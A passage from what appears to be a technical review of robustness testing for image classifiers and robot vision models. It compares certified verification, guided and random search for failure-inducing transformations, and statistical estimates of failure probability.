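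A method is called sound if it never certifies an image on which the model can fail. DeepG is sound, but it can fail to certify a robust image because its limits also admit images that no rotation produces, and the model may fail on one of those. Narrower intervals make the limits tighter. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% of the images when it divided the range into intervals of 6 degrees, and 98% with intervals of 1 degree. The network was the same both times, so at least 12% of the images were robust but not certified with the 6-degree intervals.

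Other methods differ mainly in how they describe the transformation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) explains that Semantify-NN builds the transformation into the network and treats the transformation's parameters as inputs. Ordinary verification tools can then handle rotation, shift and changes of colour. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduces PWL, a successor to DeepG that replaces each straight line with several joined pieces, which follow the pixel's value more closely.

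TSS works on a different principle, called randomised smoothing. It certifies a voting classifier, which applies many random transformations to the incoming image and returns the network's most common answer. A small extra transformation barely changes the mix of images that vote, so it can't overturn a large majority. Take a classifier that adds a random amount of brightness to each copy, following a bell curve with a standard deviation $s$. If the right class would win a share $p$ of the votes, then, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white, no brightness shift smaller than

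$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $s = 20$ grey levels and $p = 99\%$, the limit is about 46 grey levels. Rotation needs extra steps to account for interpolation. The method works with large networks because it only needs their answers, but it has to estimate $p$ from a sample of votes. Its certificates therefore hold with high confidence, whereas DeepG's are certain.

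### Certified figures beside attack figures

A certified accuracy can't be higher than true worst-case accuracy, and an accuracy from a search can't be lower:

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{search}} .$$

Together, the two figures show how much is still unknown. Wang and colleagues compare their own grid search with certified accuracies from earlier papers:

| | DeepG, certified | TSS, certified | Grid search |
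|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | at most 85.8 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 85.0 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 62.5 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 10.6 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 0.0 | 58.8 | 63.4 |

TSS comes within 5 points of the search in every row. If both figures applied to the same classifier, worst-case accuracy under rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10 would be between 63.6% and 66.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because TSS certifies the voting classifier and DeepG's figures come from other work. But it shows that a figure of 10.6%, or even zero, can come from a loose calculation rather than a fragile model.

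DeepG's main weakness used to be speed. Cohen and colleagues replaced its step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For the digits at intervals of 1 degree, this cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4. The result stayed at 98%, which is every digit the network classifies correctly when upright. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the new version certifies 65% of images, while the network classifies 74% correctly before rotation.

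The gap is much wider on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network classifies 59% of untransformed images correctly, but Cohen and colleagues certify only 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. For another network, trained specifically to be easy to certify, the certified share is 13%, and accuracy on untransformed images is only 26%.

Durand and colleagues extend certification to camera movements, for flat objects such as road signs and runways. Turning a camera sideways changes the perspective in a way that rotating or shifting the picture can't reproduce. They certify 76% of handwritten digits for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for 10. For a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certify 16% of images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

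The method could not prove the classifier right on the remaining 84% and 99% of runway images. Durand and colleagues take this as a sign of practical vulnerability, but some of those images may be robust, as the 12% of digits were in the DeepG test. A search over camera angles on the same images would settle part of the question, because any failure it found would be real.

A certificate also holds only for the specific way the software produces the image. When Durand and colleagues turned the camera by up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of images when black filled the gaps at the edges and 42% when a mirror image of the picture did. Pei and colleagues distinguish local safety, which concerns one image under every allowed transformation, from global safety, which covers every image the system could receive. All the proofs described here are local, so a model with a certificate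 for every test image could still fail on a new image, even an unrotated one.

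## How are weather, lighting and scene parameters searched, and does guidance beat chance?

A test of a robot's vision may vary the position and orientation of objects and the direction and brightness of the light. Describing these can easily take ten or more parameters, and each trial may require a simulator to render the scene and run the robot through its task. Simulators usually don't provide gradients, which rules out gradient ascent, and DIRECT slows down quickly with each extra parameter. Many testers instead use evolutionary search, which needs only a score for each trial.

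### How an evolutionary search works

In *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, Humeniuk and Reid (2024) tested two simulated robot arms that move cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A network estimates each box's position and angle from an image taken by a camera above the belt. Each candidate test scene is a list of ten numbers: two coordinates and an angle for each of three boxes, and the brightness of the light.

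The search starts with 40 random candidates. The simulator runs the robot on each one, and a fitness score measures how close the scene came to causing a failure. With $e_p$ for the largest position error among the boxes, in centimetres, and $e_r$ for the largest angle error, in degrees, the score is

$$F = \tfrac12\, e_p + \tfrac12\, e_r .$$

If the network misplaces one box by 0.8 cm and misjudges another's angle by 3 degrees, the score is 1.9.

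Selection favours the highest-scoring candidates as parents of new ones. Crossover cuts two parents' lists at the same random point and swaps the ends. If the cut comes after the sixth number, one child gets its first two boxes from one parent and its third box and lighting from the other. Mutation raises or lowers some numbers by 10%, or moves one box to a new random place. Candidates with overlapping boxes get a low score, and the search deletes near-copies. The simulator then runs the new candidates, and the cycle repeats until all 220 trials are used.

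A search can also pursue several goals at once. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) looks for small patches of discoloured light that stop a robot from finding the screws in a laptop. Seven numbers describe a patch: the two coordinates of its centre, its radius, how softly its edge fades, and how much it changes red, green and blue. The search tries to reduce the detector's confidence and the overlap between the detected and true outlines of the screw, while keeping the patch small and faint. As in *TESTNAV*, the search keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

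On three industrial screw detectors, guided search had failure rates of 10.4 to 26.3%, compared with 1.5 to 9.9% for random search within the same limits. The guided patches were also smaller or fainter, but this is less impressive because random search did not select for small or faint patches.

### Judging answers without labels

A simulator provides the correct answer automatically because the program placed the boxes. Photographs from a moving car seldom have labels, so testers use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the model's answers to an original and an altered input should compare. The simplest is prediction-preservation, which requires that a harmless change not affect the answer. For example, a steering network should output almost the same angle whether or not the tester adds fog. Other rules require a specific change. If the tester mirrors the picture, a 10-degree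 left turn should become a 10-degree right turn.

This kind of oracle needs a tolerance because a steering angle never stays exactly the same, and a tighter tolerance produces more failures from the same trials. The oracle also raises false alarms when the change in the image should alter how the car drives. For example, a driver should slow down in fog even though the road is the same, so a rule requiring the same speed would count sensible driving as a failure.

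Metamorphic relations are useful even where labels exist, because an ordinary pass-or-fail test could miss an error such as a detector finding a screw but drawing its outline well to one side. Isaku and colleagues checked whether the patches that had caused no failure still produced large changes in confidence or position. For the steadiest of the three detectors, about 1% of those patches broke the confidence rule and almost none broke the position rule.

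### Neuron coverage, loss and variety

The early tools differ mainly in what they search for. DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) added fog, rain, blur and changes of position to road images and checked steering networks with a metamorphic relation. It searched for combinations of transformations that raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where code that no test runs could contain an undetected bug.

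DeepHunter (2019) also searched for coverage, using a loop known as fuzzing. It picks an image from a queue, alters it at random, and puts the result back in the queue if it raises coverage. After it has altered an image $g$ times, the probability of choosing that image again is

$$P = \max\!\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{g}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast the probability falls and $p_{\min}$ keeps it above zero. This spreads the trials over more images.

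Sensei, by Gao and colleagues (2020), uses an evolutionary search to find a high-loss combination of changes, such as rotation, shift and brightness, for each training image, then trains the network on the result. It is a guided counterpart of worst-of-10 training. DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab and colleagues (2021), searches for variety. It sorts test inputs into a map by features such as how bold or slanted a handwritten digit is, and keeps the input closest to failing in each cell. The tester can then see which kinds of input cause failures or come close, whereas a search for high loss alone might return many versions of one failure.

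### Does coverage guidance earn its cost?

Neuron coverage has a weakness as a guide because an image can activate new neurons without bringing the model closer to an error. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested whether it helps. They altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness and position of crowd photographs and recorded a failure when a person detector's precision fell to a set fraction of its value on the original. In some runs, the altered image also had to raise neuron coverage. They then retrained the detector with the failures they found.

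Retraining without the coverage requirement improved the detector's performance on corrupted images by 39.3% relative to the original detector, compared with 36.7% with the requirement. Only two of the ten retrained detectors were trained without it, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that coverage helped. The experiment tested coverage as a filter on failures, which is a narrower role than choosing what to try next.

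In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used coverage to guide the search. They combined seven coverage measures with three ways of choosing the next image and four image sets, for 84 runs of up to 15,000 rounds each. The image changes included fog, rain, brightness and blur. The slowest measure, which divides each neuron's range of activity into 1,500 sections and counts those the tests reach, took more than two days on average. The fastest, which calculates how far an image lies from the centre of its class in the network's final layer, took 128 minutes. Retraining on the failures improved the networks by similar amounts whichever measure had guided the search.

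None of the 84 runs was unguided, so the study can't show whether any measure beats chance. Its figures do give a reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the failures from three of the searches reached these levels of coverage:

| Search guided by | Neuron coverage, % | Section coverage, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 63.1 | 74.9 |
| Section coverage | 63.7 | 75.8 |
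| Distance from class centre | 66.2 | 79.8 |

Neuron coverage and section coverage are both highest in the third row. If guidance steered each search towards its own target, neuron coverage would be highest in the first row and section coverage in the second. On all four image sets, guiding by distance gave higher neuron coverage than guiding by neuron coverage. The searches may have found different numbers of failures, which would also affect coverage, but the slower measures clearly didn't guide the search well enough to justify two days of computing.

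The choice of starting images mattered more. One method mostly kept altering its most recent images. It found failures from only 7% of the available originals, and networks retrained on those failures lost 21 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Another method limited how many times it altered each original. It found failures from 78% of the originals, and retraining on those failures barely reduced accuracy.

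### Eva-VLA

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for physical conditions that make four such models fail at tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They searched three kinds of condition separately.

The first is the orientation of an important object, given by three angles that together allow any rotation. The second is a pool of light with four parameters: the coordinates of its centre $c$, its width $\sigma$ and its intensity $I$. At a point $z$ the light adds

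$$L(z) = I \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limits on the light exclude scenes too bright or dark for the camera to record anything. The third condition, set by two parameters, is the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table.

Let $a_i$ be the robot's movement at step $i$ in the original scene and $a'_i$ its movement in the altered one. The search maximises

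$$-\sum_{i}\cos(a_i,a'_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{task failed}].$$

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the first term rewards scenes that push the robot off its usual path. But a robot can often do a job in more than one way, so an unusual path may still succeed. The large bonus $\lambda$ therefore ranks failures above unusual paths that succeed.

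The optimiser, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary method that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters. In each iteration it draws ten sets of values, runs the robot on each, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best, and stretches the distribution in the directions that raised the score. Liu, Ruan and colleagues allowed 50 iterations, or up to 500 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks that fail, averaged over four groups of tasks, for random and then optimised parameter values.

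| Model | Unaltered | Rotation: random, optimised | Light: random, optimised | Picture on table: random, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56, 83 | 38, 63 | 33, 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42, 68 | 26, 48 | 21, 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5, 88 | 12.5, 34.5 | 14.3, 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35, 86 | 5, 12 | 12, 46 |

Optimisation makes every condition more harmful, but to very different degrees. For π0.5, the worst rotations found cause failure in 86% of tasks and the worst lighting in only 12%. In one group of tasks, π0.5's failure rate under rotation rose from 18% to 93% after 40 iterations and ended at 98%. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues made the final distribution ten times as wide, the rate fell back to 18%, so the model copes with most orientations but fails at particular ones.

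These figures don't show that the optimiser beats random search with the same budget. The random columns give the failure rate for unselected random values, whereas the optimiser had up to 500 runs to find bad ones. Placing the picture on the table at random makes π0.5 fail 12% of the time. If a tester tried ten random positions for each task and kept the worst, the failure rate could be anywhere from 12%, if the same tasks fail at every position, to 72%, if all tasks are equally vulnerable. The optimiser's 46% is within that range, and ten positions would use a fiftieth of its budget.

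### Rare failures leave more room for guidance

A fair comparison gives guided search and random sampling the same number of trials and counts every call to the model. *VLTest* (2026), which looks for failures in models that take images and text as input, allows each method 1,000 calls, including those a search uses to score its options.

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) ran guided and random search with similar numbers of trials. Their tool, ISU-Test, renders the inside of a car from 19 features, including the driver's build, the seat belt, a child seat, luggage and the light outside. A model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The fitness score is the weighted share of correct answers, with a weight of 0.10 for important features, such as the seat belt or a child, and 0.05 for less important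 ones, such as the driver's mood. The guided search uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for varied scenes with low scores.

Sorokin and Friedl counted failures under several rules. Under the strictest, a scene fails if any answer is wrong, while the others also require the wrong answers to reach a minimum total weight. The table gives the percentage of scenes that fail.

| Weight of wrong answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash: guided, random | GPT-5-Chat: guided, random | BMW prototype: guided, random |
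|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60.0, 38.2 | 88.2, 71.7 | 66.5, 37.2 |
| At least 0.1 | 29.7, 4.2 | 46.5, 18.7 | 32.7, 12.2 |
| At least 0.2 | 15.2, 1.5 | 10.5, 1.8 | 20.8, 5.7 |
| At least 0.3 | 1.7, 0.0 | 3.8, 0.0 | 5.0, 0.2 |

The headline claim of a failure rate up to ten times higher comes from Gemini's result in the third row, where a scene counts as a failure only if, for example, the model is wrong about both the seat belt and the child seat. Under the strictest rule, the guided rate is only 1.6 times the random one. For all three systems, the advantage grows as failures become rarer. MoonDream2, a small model, made at least one mistake in every scene, so guidance could not raise that rate.

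Many of the extra failures found by guided search are probably similar to one another. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing scenes by appearance, and for Gemini and GPT-5-Chat, guided and random search both found failures in every group. Guidance increased the variety of failures more when the models had to describe the scene in their own words. For Gemini, guided search then found failures in 86% of the groups and random search in 24%, although guided search also ran about 50% more trials.

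*Where World Models Break* (2026) tests a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on a library of 12,016 natural inputs. It compares search methods limited to 64 queries each. Random search reached a set level of failure in 10.9% of runs. A Bayesian search, which estimates the scores of untried inputs and favours those with bad or uncertain estimates, did so in 40.6%, and the paper's own method did so in 54.7%.

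The 10.9% implies that only about 0.2% of the library, or about 20 inputs, lies above the chosen level. At that rate, random search would need nearly 300 queries to match the Bayesian search and about 440 to match the paper's method. Guidance therefore reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly five to seven. The worst scores each search found were much closer, averaging 1.51 for random search and 1.57 for the paper's method, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on where the tester sets the level.

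The number of parameters matters mainly because having more of them can make failures rarer, but it doesn't always. ISU-Test has 19 features, yet more than a third of its random scenes make Gemini fail under the strictest rule. A tester can estimate the failure rate with a few dozen random trials before deciding whether a guided search is worth building.

### The score has to measure the right failure

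Humeniuk and Reid's results for two robot arms seem to contradict this pattern, because guidance helped with the arm that failed often and hardly at all with the one that failed rarely. One arm lifts boxes by suction, and the other grips them between two parallel fingers. Guided and random search each had five runs of 220 trials per arm.

| | Suction: guided, random | Parallel fingers: guided, random |
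|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 1,082, 1,093 | 1,084, 1,100 |
| Failures | 794, 532 | 34, 27 |
| Failures with a vision error | 782, 510 | 12, 9 |
| Near-failures | 45, 26 | 112, 33 |

For the suction arm, guidance raised the failure rate from 49% to 73%. For the other arm, the search found 34 failures with guidance and 27 without. Chance could easily produce that difference, although Humeniuk and Reid count it as 26% more failures.

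The fitness score, which measures the vision network's errors, explains much of the difference. Those errors caused nearly all of the suction arm's failures. About two thirds of the other arm's failures happened although the network had located the boxes correctly, for instance because the fingers didn't fit between two boxes. The score didn't reward placing boxes close together. The search did find more than three times as many near-failures, in which the network was noticeably wrong but the robot still finished the job. The budget was also small, allowing only four or five more generations of 40 after the 40 random candidates.

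Guided search placed the boxes in more varied ways than random search, but the two did not differ significantly in the variety of failure modes they found. Retraining the vision network on the failures and near-failures from either search fixed more than 98% of them. Random scenes might therefore be enough for a team that only wants retraining data.

In driving tests, the choice of score also affects what a search finds. In *DeepQTest*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to change the traffic around a simulated car driving in real weather recorded in San Francisco. They compared three scores as the reward, based on the time left before a collision, the distance to obstacles and the jerkiness of the ride, and the first worked best overall. The trained programs caused more collisions than random changes did, and sooner, but a full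 comparison would also count the simulator runs used in training.

### Cheap trials favour chance

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, found random sampling more efficient than guided search. They trained a generator to turn a list of 32 numbers and a label into a new image of a handwritten digit or an item of clothing. Unlike fog density, these numbers have no physical meaning, but the search problem is similar. The guided search looked for images that were plausible according to the generator and left the classifier uncertain. Both methods ran until they had found 1,000 failures, and people then removed images that were unrealistic or no longer matched their label.

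| | Digits: guided, random | Clothing: guided, random |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 3,324, 300,256 | 3,617, 12,128 |
| Computing time | 17 min 50 s, 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s, 6 min 57 s |
| Valid failures | 310, 663 | 542, 687 |
| Computing time per valid failure | 3.5 s, 0.5 s | 2.6 s, 0.6 s |

For digits, guided search needed about a ninetieth as many candidates as random sampling but took three times as long. Guided search measures uncertainty by running the classifier repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random, so each candidate took about 0.3 seconds, compared with a thousandth of a second for a random one. Checking an image by eye took another 1.7 seconds. Including that check, finding a valid failure took about 9 seconds with guided search and 3 with random sampling.

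Slower trials would reverse this result. One trial of Humeniuk and Reid's suction arm takes about 280 seconds. At that speed, testing 300,256 random candidates would take more than two and a half years, while testing the 3,324 guided ones would take 11 days, or longer if the search also had to simulate intermediate versions.

When trials are this slow, a cheap prediction can decide which of them to run. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested robot models on picking up objects in a simulator. After some initial trials, their program trains a simple classifier to predict from an object's type, position and orientation whether the robot will fail. It then proposes a batch of random scenes, ranks them by how different they are from those already tried, and runs the first one with a predicted failure. A second version gives each scene the score

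$$\alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ is the distance from earlier scenes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises during the test to at most 0.85, so the search explores first and concentrates on likely failures later.

One of the robot models, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 64.4% of the scenes from a comparison method and 34.7% of the scenes that the guided method chose. Both tests used the same model and differed only in the choice of scenes, though Kanwal and colleagues call the difference a drop in the success rate.

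### When the failure is the test's fault

A guided search finds errors in its oracle as readily as errors in the model. In Byun and colleagues' test on digits, people rejected 69% of the failures from guided search and 34% of those from random sampling. Scoring images by the model's uncertainty is a likely cause, because an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 would also leave a person uncertain.

Invalid images become a bigger problem as models improve. Riccio and Tonella cite one of their earlier studies, in which a failure was more likely to be an invalid image when the model under test was good. Suppose a search finds 100 real failures and 100 invalid images. If a better model cuts the real failures to ten but still gives the "wrong" answer on every invalid image, the invalid share rises from 50% to 91%. A search's raw failure count can therefore greatly understate the progress from one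 model to the next. Invalid images also tend to raise coverage, so a coverage-guided search may favour them.

Automatic filters help with some transformations. DeepHunter discards an altered image if its pixels differ too much from the original's, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues adapted this check for their crowd scenes. Vekariya and colleagues left out strict pixel limits because these could exclude harmless fog and changes of light. Their search can therefore explore a wider range of realistic weather, but it is also more likely to accept fog that hides the object.

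Objects in rendered scenes are arranged normally but may not look as they would to a real camera. Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of their scenes in a real car, using a doll for the baby, and a majority of three people judged that each photograph matched its rendering. BMW's lighter prototype was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89% of the features. With 12 features per scene, the other 11% amounts to an average of 1.3 disagreements per scene. Under the strictest rule, where one wrong answer makes a scene fail, many scenes could pass in one version and fail in the other.

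For robots, a scene can be realistic and still make the task impossible. Eva-VLA lets objects take any orientation, to imitate accidents such as a knocked-over cup. In some orientations, the gripper may have nothing to hold, and nothing can be placed in an upside-down bowl. The 86% failure rate for π0.5 doesn't distinguish such cases from perception errors. A person controlling the same simulated arm could attempt a sample of the failed tasks to show how many were possible.

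## How does random sampling yield a failure probability?

A search can find an angle at which the model fails, but it does not show how often a camera in use will tilt that far. To estimate how often the model fails on an image $x$, a tester draws transformations at random from a stated distribution and counts the failures. The fraction of draws on which the model fails estimates the failure probability $p(x)$, and the fraction it gets right estimates its probabilistic robustness, $1-p(x)$.

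Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave the first formal definition for neural networks. They wanted an alternative to methods that try to prove that no error exists. Once such a method finds an error, its verdict is the same for a network that fails at one angle in a million as for one that fails at half of them. Their definition needs a distribution $r$ and a failure score $s$, which is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when it errs. The margin with its sign reversed, $s(\theta)=-m(\theta)$, is such a score. The failure fraction is then

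$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\theta\sim r}\big[s(\theta)\ge 0\big].$$

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the measure to images of bowel tissue under six natural corruptions. A ResNet-18 network classifies 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness is much lower. ResNet-50 is more accurate on unaltered images but not consistently more robust.

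### From a failure count to a bound

Suppose a tester rotates an image by 1,000 random angles and the model errs at 20 of them. The estimated failure fraction $\hat p$ is 2%, but another 1,000 angles would probably give a slightly different figure. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the right-hand side is 4.3 percentage points, so the true failure fraction is between 0 and 6.3%.

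The exact binomial interval is narrower. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the failure fraction at which a count of $f$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only $\delta/2$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{f}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The lower limit is the failure fraction at which $f$ or more failures would be equally unlikely. For 20 failures in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. A tester can therefore use the exact method to show that the failure fraction is below 5%, but would need about 2,050 draws at the same observed rate to show this with Hoeffding's inequality.

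Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it uses the same width for every failure fraction, so that width must also cover a fraction of one half, where counts vary most from sample to sample. The exact interval is narrower when failures are rare because the count then varies less. With no failures, the exact interval reduces to the kind of bound already described for a clean run.

Like the bound for a clean run, these intervals apply only to the one image. The same formulas bound the average failure rate over all images if the tester draws a new image with each new angle.

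The tester must also choose the number of draws in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that Hoeffding's bound holds only at a fixed sample size. A tester who recalculates the interval after every draw and stops as soon as it falls below 5% has many opportunities to get a favourable result by chance.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed number of draws is wasteful, because a few dozen can show that an image fails far too often while a borderline image may need thousands. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid whenever the tester stops. Its margin of error after $n$ draws is

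$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With 1,000 draws at 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 7.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the fixed-size bound. Reaching 4.3 would take over three times as many draws.

The tester chooses a tolerance $\tau$, which is 5% in all of PRoA's experiments. The program draws transformations in batches. After each batch, it certifies the image if $\hat p + \varepsilon \le \tau$, rejects it if $\hat p - \varepsilon > \tau$, and otherwise draws another batch, up to a maximum.

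The seven transformations are rotation, shift, scaling, Gaussian blur, and changes in hue, in saturation, and in brightness and contrast together. On ImageNet, rotations go up to 30 degrees either way, shifts up to 30% of the image width, and scaling up to 30%. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend tested four networks on 500 ImageNet images, with a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. The table shows the average number of draws per image and the share of images certified.

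| Network | Rotation | Brightness and contrast | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 5,820 draws, 54% | 7,930 draws, 40% | 2,420 draws, 17% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7,860 draws, 43% | 6,650 draws, 62% | 3,180 draws, 6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4,970 draws, 49% | 9,370 draws, 65% | 3,790 draws, 17% |
| ViT-Base | 7,260 draws, 41% | 9,950 draws, 34% | 5,020 draws, 30% |

ViT-Base is the most accurate of the four models on unaltered images (85.2%), but it has the lowest certified share for rotation and for brightness with contrast.

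Blur needs the fewest draws on every network because so many blurred images fail often. By the formula, PRoA can reject an image that fails half the time after only about 80 draws, but it needs about 6,900 to certify one that never fails. A test with a fixed number of draws could certify the second image at the same confidence after 449. PRoA needs many more because it is allowed to stop at any time.

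Tightening the tolerance increases the number of draws needed far more than raising the confidence does. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend lowered $\delta$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-30}$, and the certified share for rotation only fell from 32.0% to 30.3%. Lowering the tolerance from 5% to 1% would raise the number of draws from 6,900 to about 175,000, because it grows roughly with the square of $1/\tau$.

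PRoA also counts some draws as failures even when the model's answer doesn't change. Let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image. A draw passes only if no class probability moves by $d$ or more, which guarantees that the answer stays the same. If the top class falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and the rest is spread thinly over many classes, the draw fails although the answer is the same. The certified shares therefore probably understate how often the answer stays the same.

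On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend also ran a grid search and measured accuracy under random transformations. For their ordinary network, the certified share lies between the two:

| | Grid search | Certified, 5% tolerance | Random transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 26.9 | 32.0 | 76.8 |
| Scaling up to 30% | 45.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Shift up to 30% | 62.8 | 79.4 | 89.6 |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 72.6 | 84.1 | 92.7 |

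For scaling, at least a fifth of the images fail somewhere on the grid but at no more than 5% of the allowed values. For rotation, the tolerance makes little difference, so most images that fail at some angle seem to fail at many angles. PRoA's strict rule may partly explain this. For a network trained against adversarial images, PRoA certified 12.9% of images under rotation, although 16.7% passed the whole grid search.

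### Multi-level splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling becomes expensive when failures are very rare. If a model fails at one transformation in a million, a tester needs about 100 million draws to see 100 failures, and the estimate would still have a standard error of 10%. Multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones:

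1. Draw 10,000 parameter values from the stated distribution and calculate the failure score at each.
2. Set a level that the highest-scoring tenth of the values reach. Record the fraction, 0.1, and discard the other values.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the parameter range or falls below the current level.
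5. Raise the level in the same way and repeat, until at least a tenth of the values have a score of zero or more. Those are failures, and their share is the last fraction.
6. Multiply the fractions.

With levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and $L_0=-\infty$, the result is an estimate of

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{P}\big[s(\theta)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(\theta)\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If five rounds each keep a tenth of the values and 30% of the values in the sixth are failures, the estimated failure fraction is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million.

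The method steers towards failures, as a guided search does, but it still returns a probability because the moves in step 4 leave the values distributed like ordinary random draws that reach the current level. Each fraction therefore estimates a conditional probability under the original distribution. If that distribution is not uniform, the rule for accepting a step must also account for how likely the new value is.

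Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with 10 billion draws. Those draws took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two methods agreed closely where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure them well.

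Six inputs is about the number of parameters in a natural transformation, which is encouraging, but Webb and colleagues' image experiments used only pixel noise. Their settings also suit small networks, because one round with 10,000 values and 1,000 steps for each takes about 10 million evaluations. A few thousand plain random draws would be enough to estimate a failure fraction of 1%.

Splitting can also miss failures altogether. The estimate is unbiased if step 4 samples perfectly and the score varies continuously, but real runs take a limited number of steps. If the failures lie in one narrow band of angles and the score is no higher just outside it than anywhere else, the score can't guide later draws to the band unless an early draw lands in it. The scattered failing angles in Engstrom and colleagues' plots suggest this could happen with rotation.

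An estimate from splitting comes without a guarantee. Ray and Thakkar note that rare-event methods usually report a single figure or an interval that becomes accurate only as the sample grows, whereas Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial bound hold at any sample size fixed in advance. Webb and colleagues also treat any result below a chosen minimum probability as zero, so failures may still be possible when their program reports zero.

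Another way to handle rare failures is to prove part of the range safe and sample only the rest. Ray and Thakkar do this for ordinary computer programs. In their example, a proof covers the inputs that make up 99.43% of use, and each draw from the remaining 0.57% counts as much as 176 draws from the whole. The same arithmetic would work for rotation. If a certified method such as DeepG proved that a model is correct for every rotation up to 27 degrees either way, only a tenth of the range from −30 to 30 degrees would remain. With uniformly distributed angles, 59 draws from that tenth without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the overall failure fraction is below 0.5%. Sampling the whole range would take 598 draws to show the same.

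### Why failures met by a guided search give a biased rate

In Sorokin and Friedl's tests of car-interior scenes, only the share of random trials that failed estimates how often a model fails on scenes drawn from the test's distribution. The share of guided-search trials that failed was up to ten times as large for the same model, so treating it as a failure rate could overstate how often the model fails.

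The same happens with other kinds of AI test. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing a limited number of tasks for testing AI agents. On a set of programming tasks, picking those that looked hardest exposed a median of 53.0 failures, compared with 27.4 for a random sample of the same size. Picking hard tasks found failures early but gave a poor estimate of the success rate on the full set.

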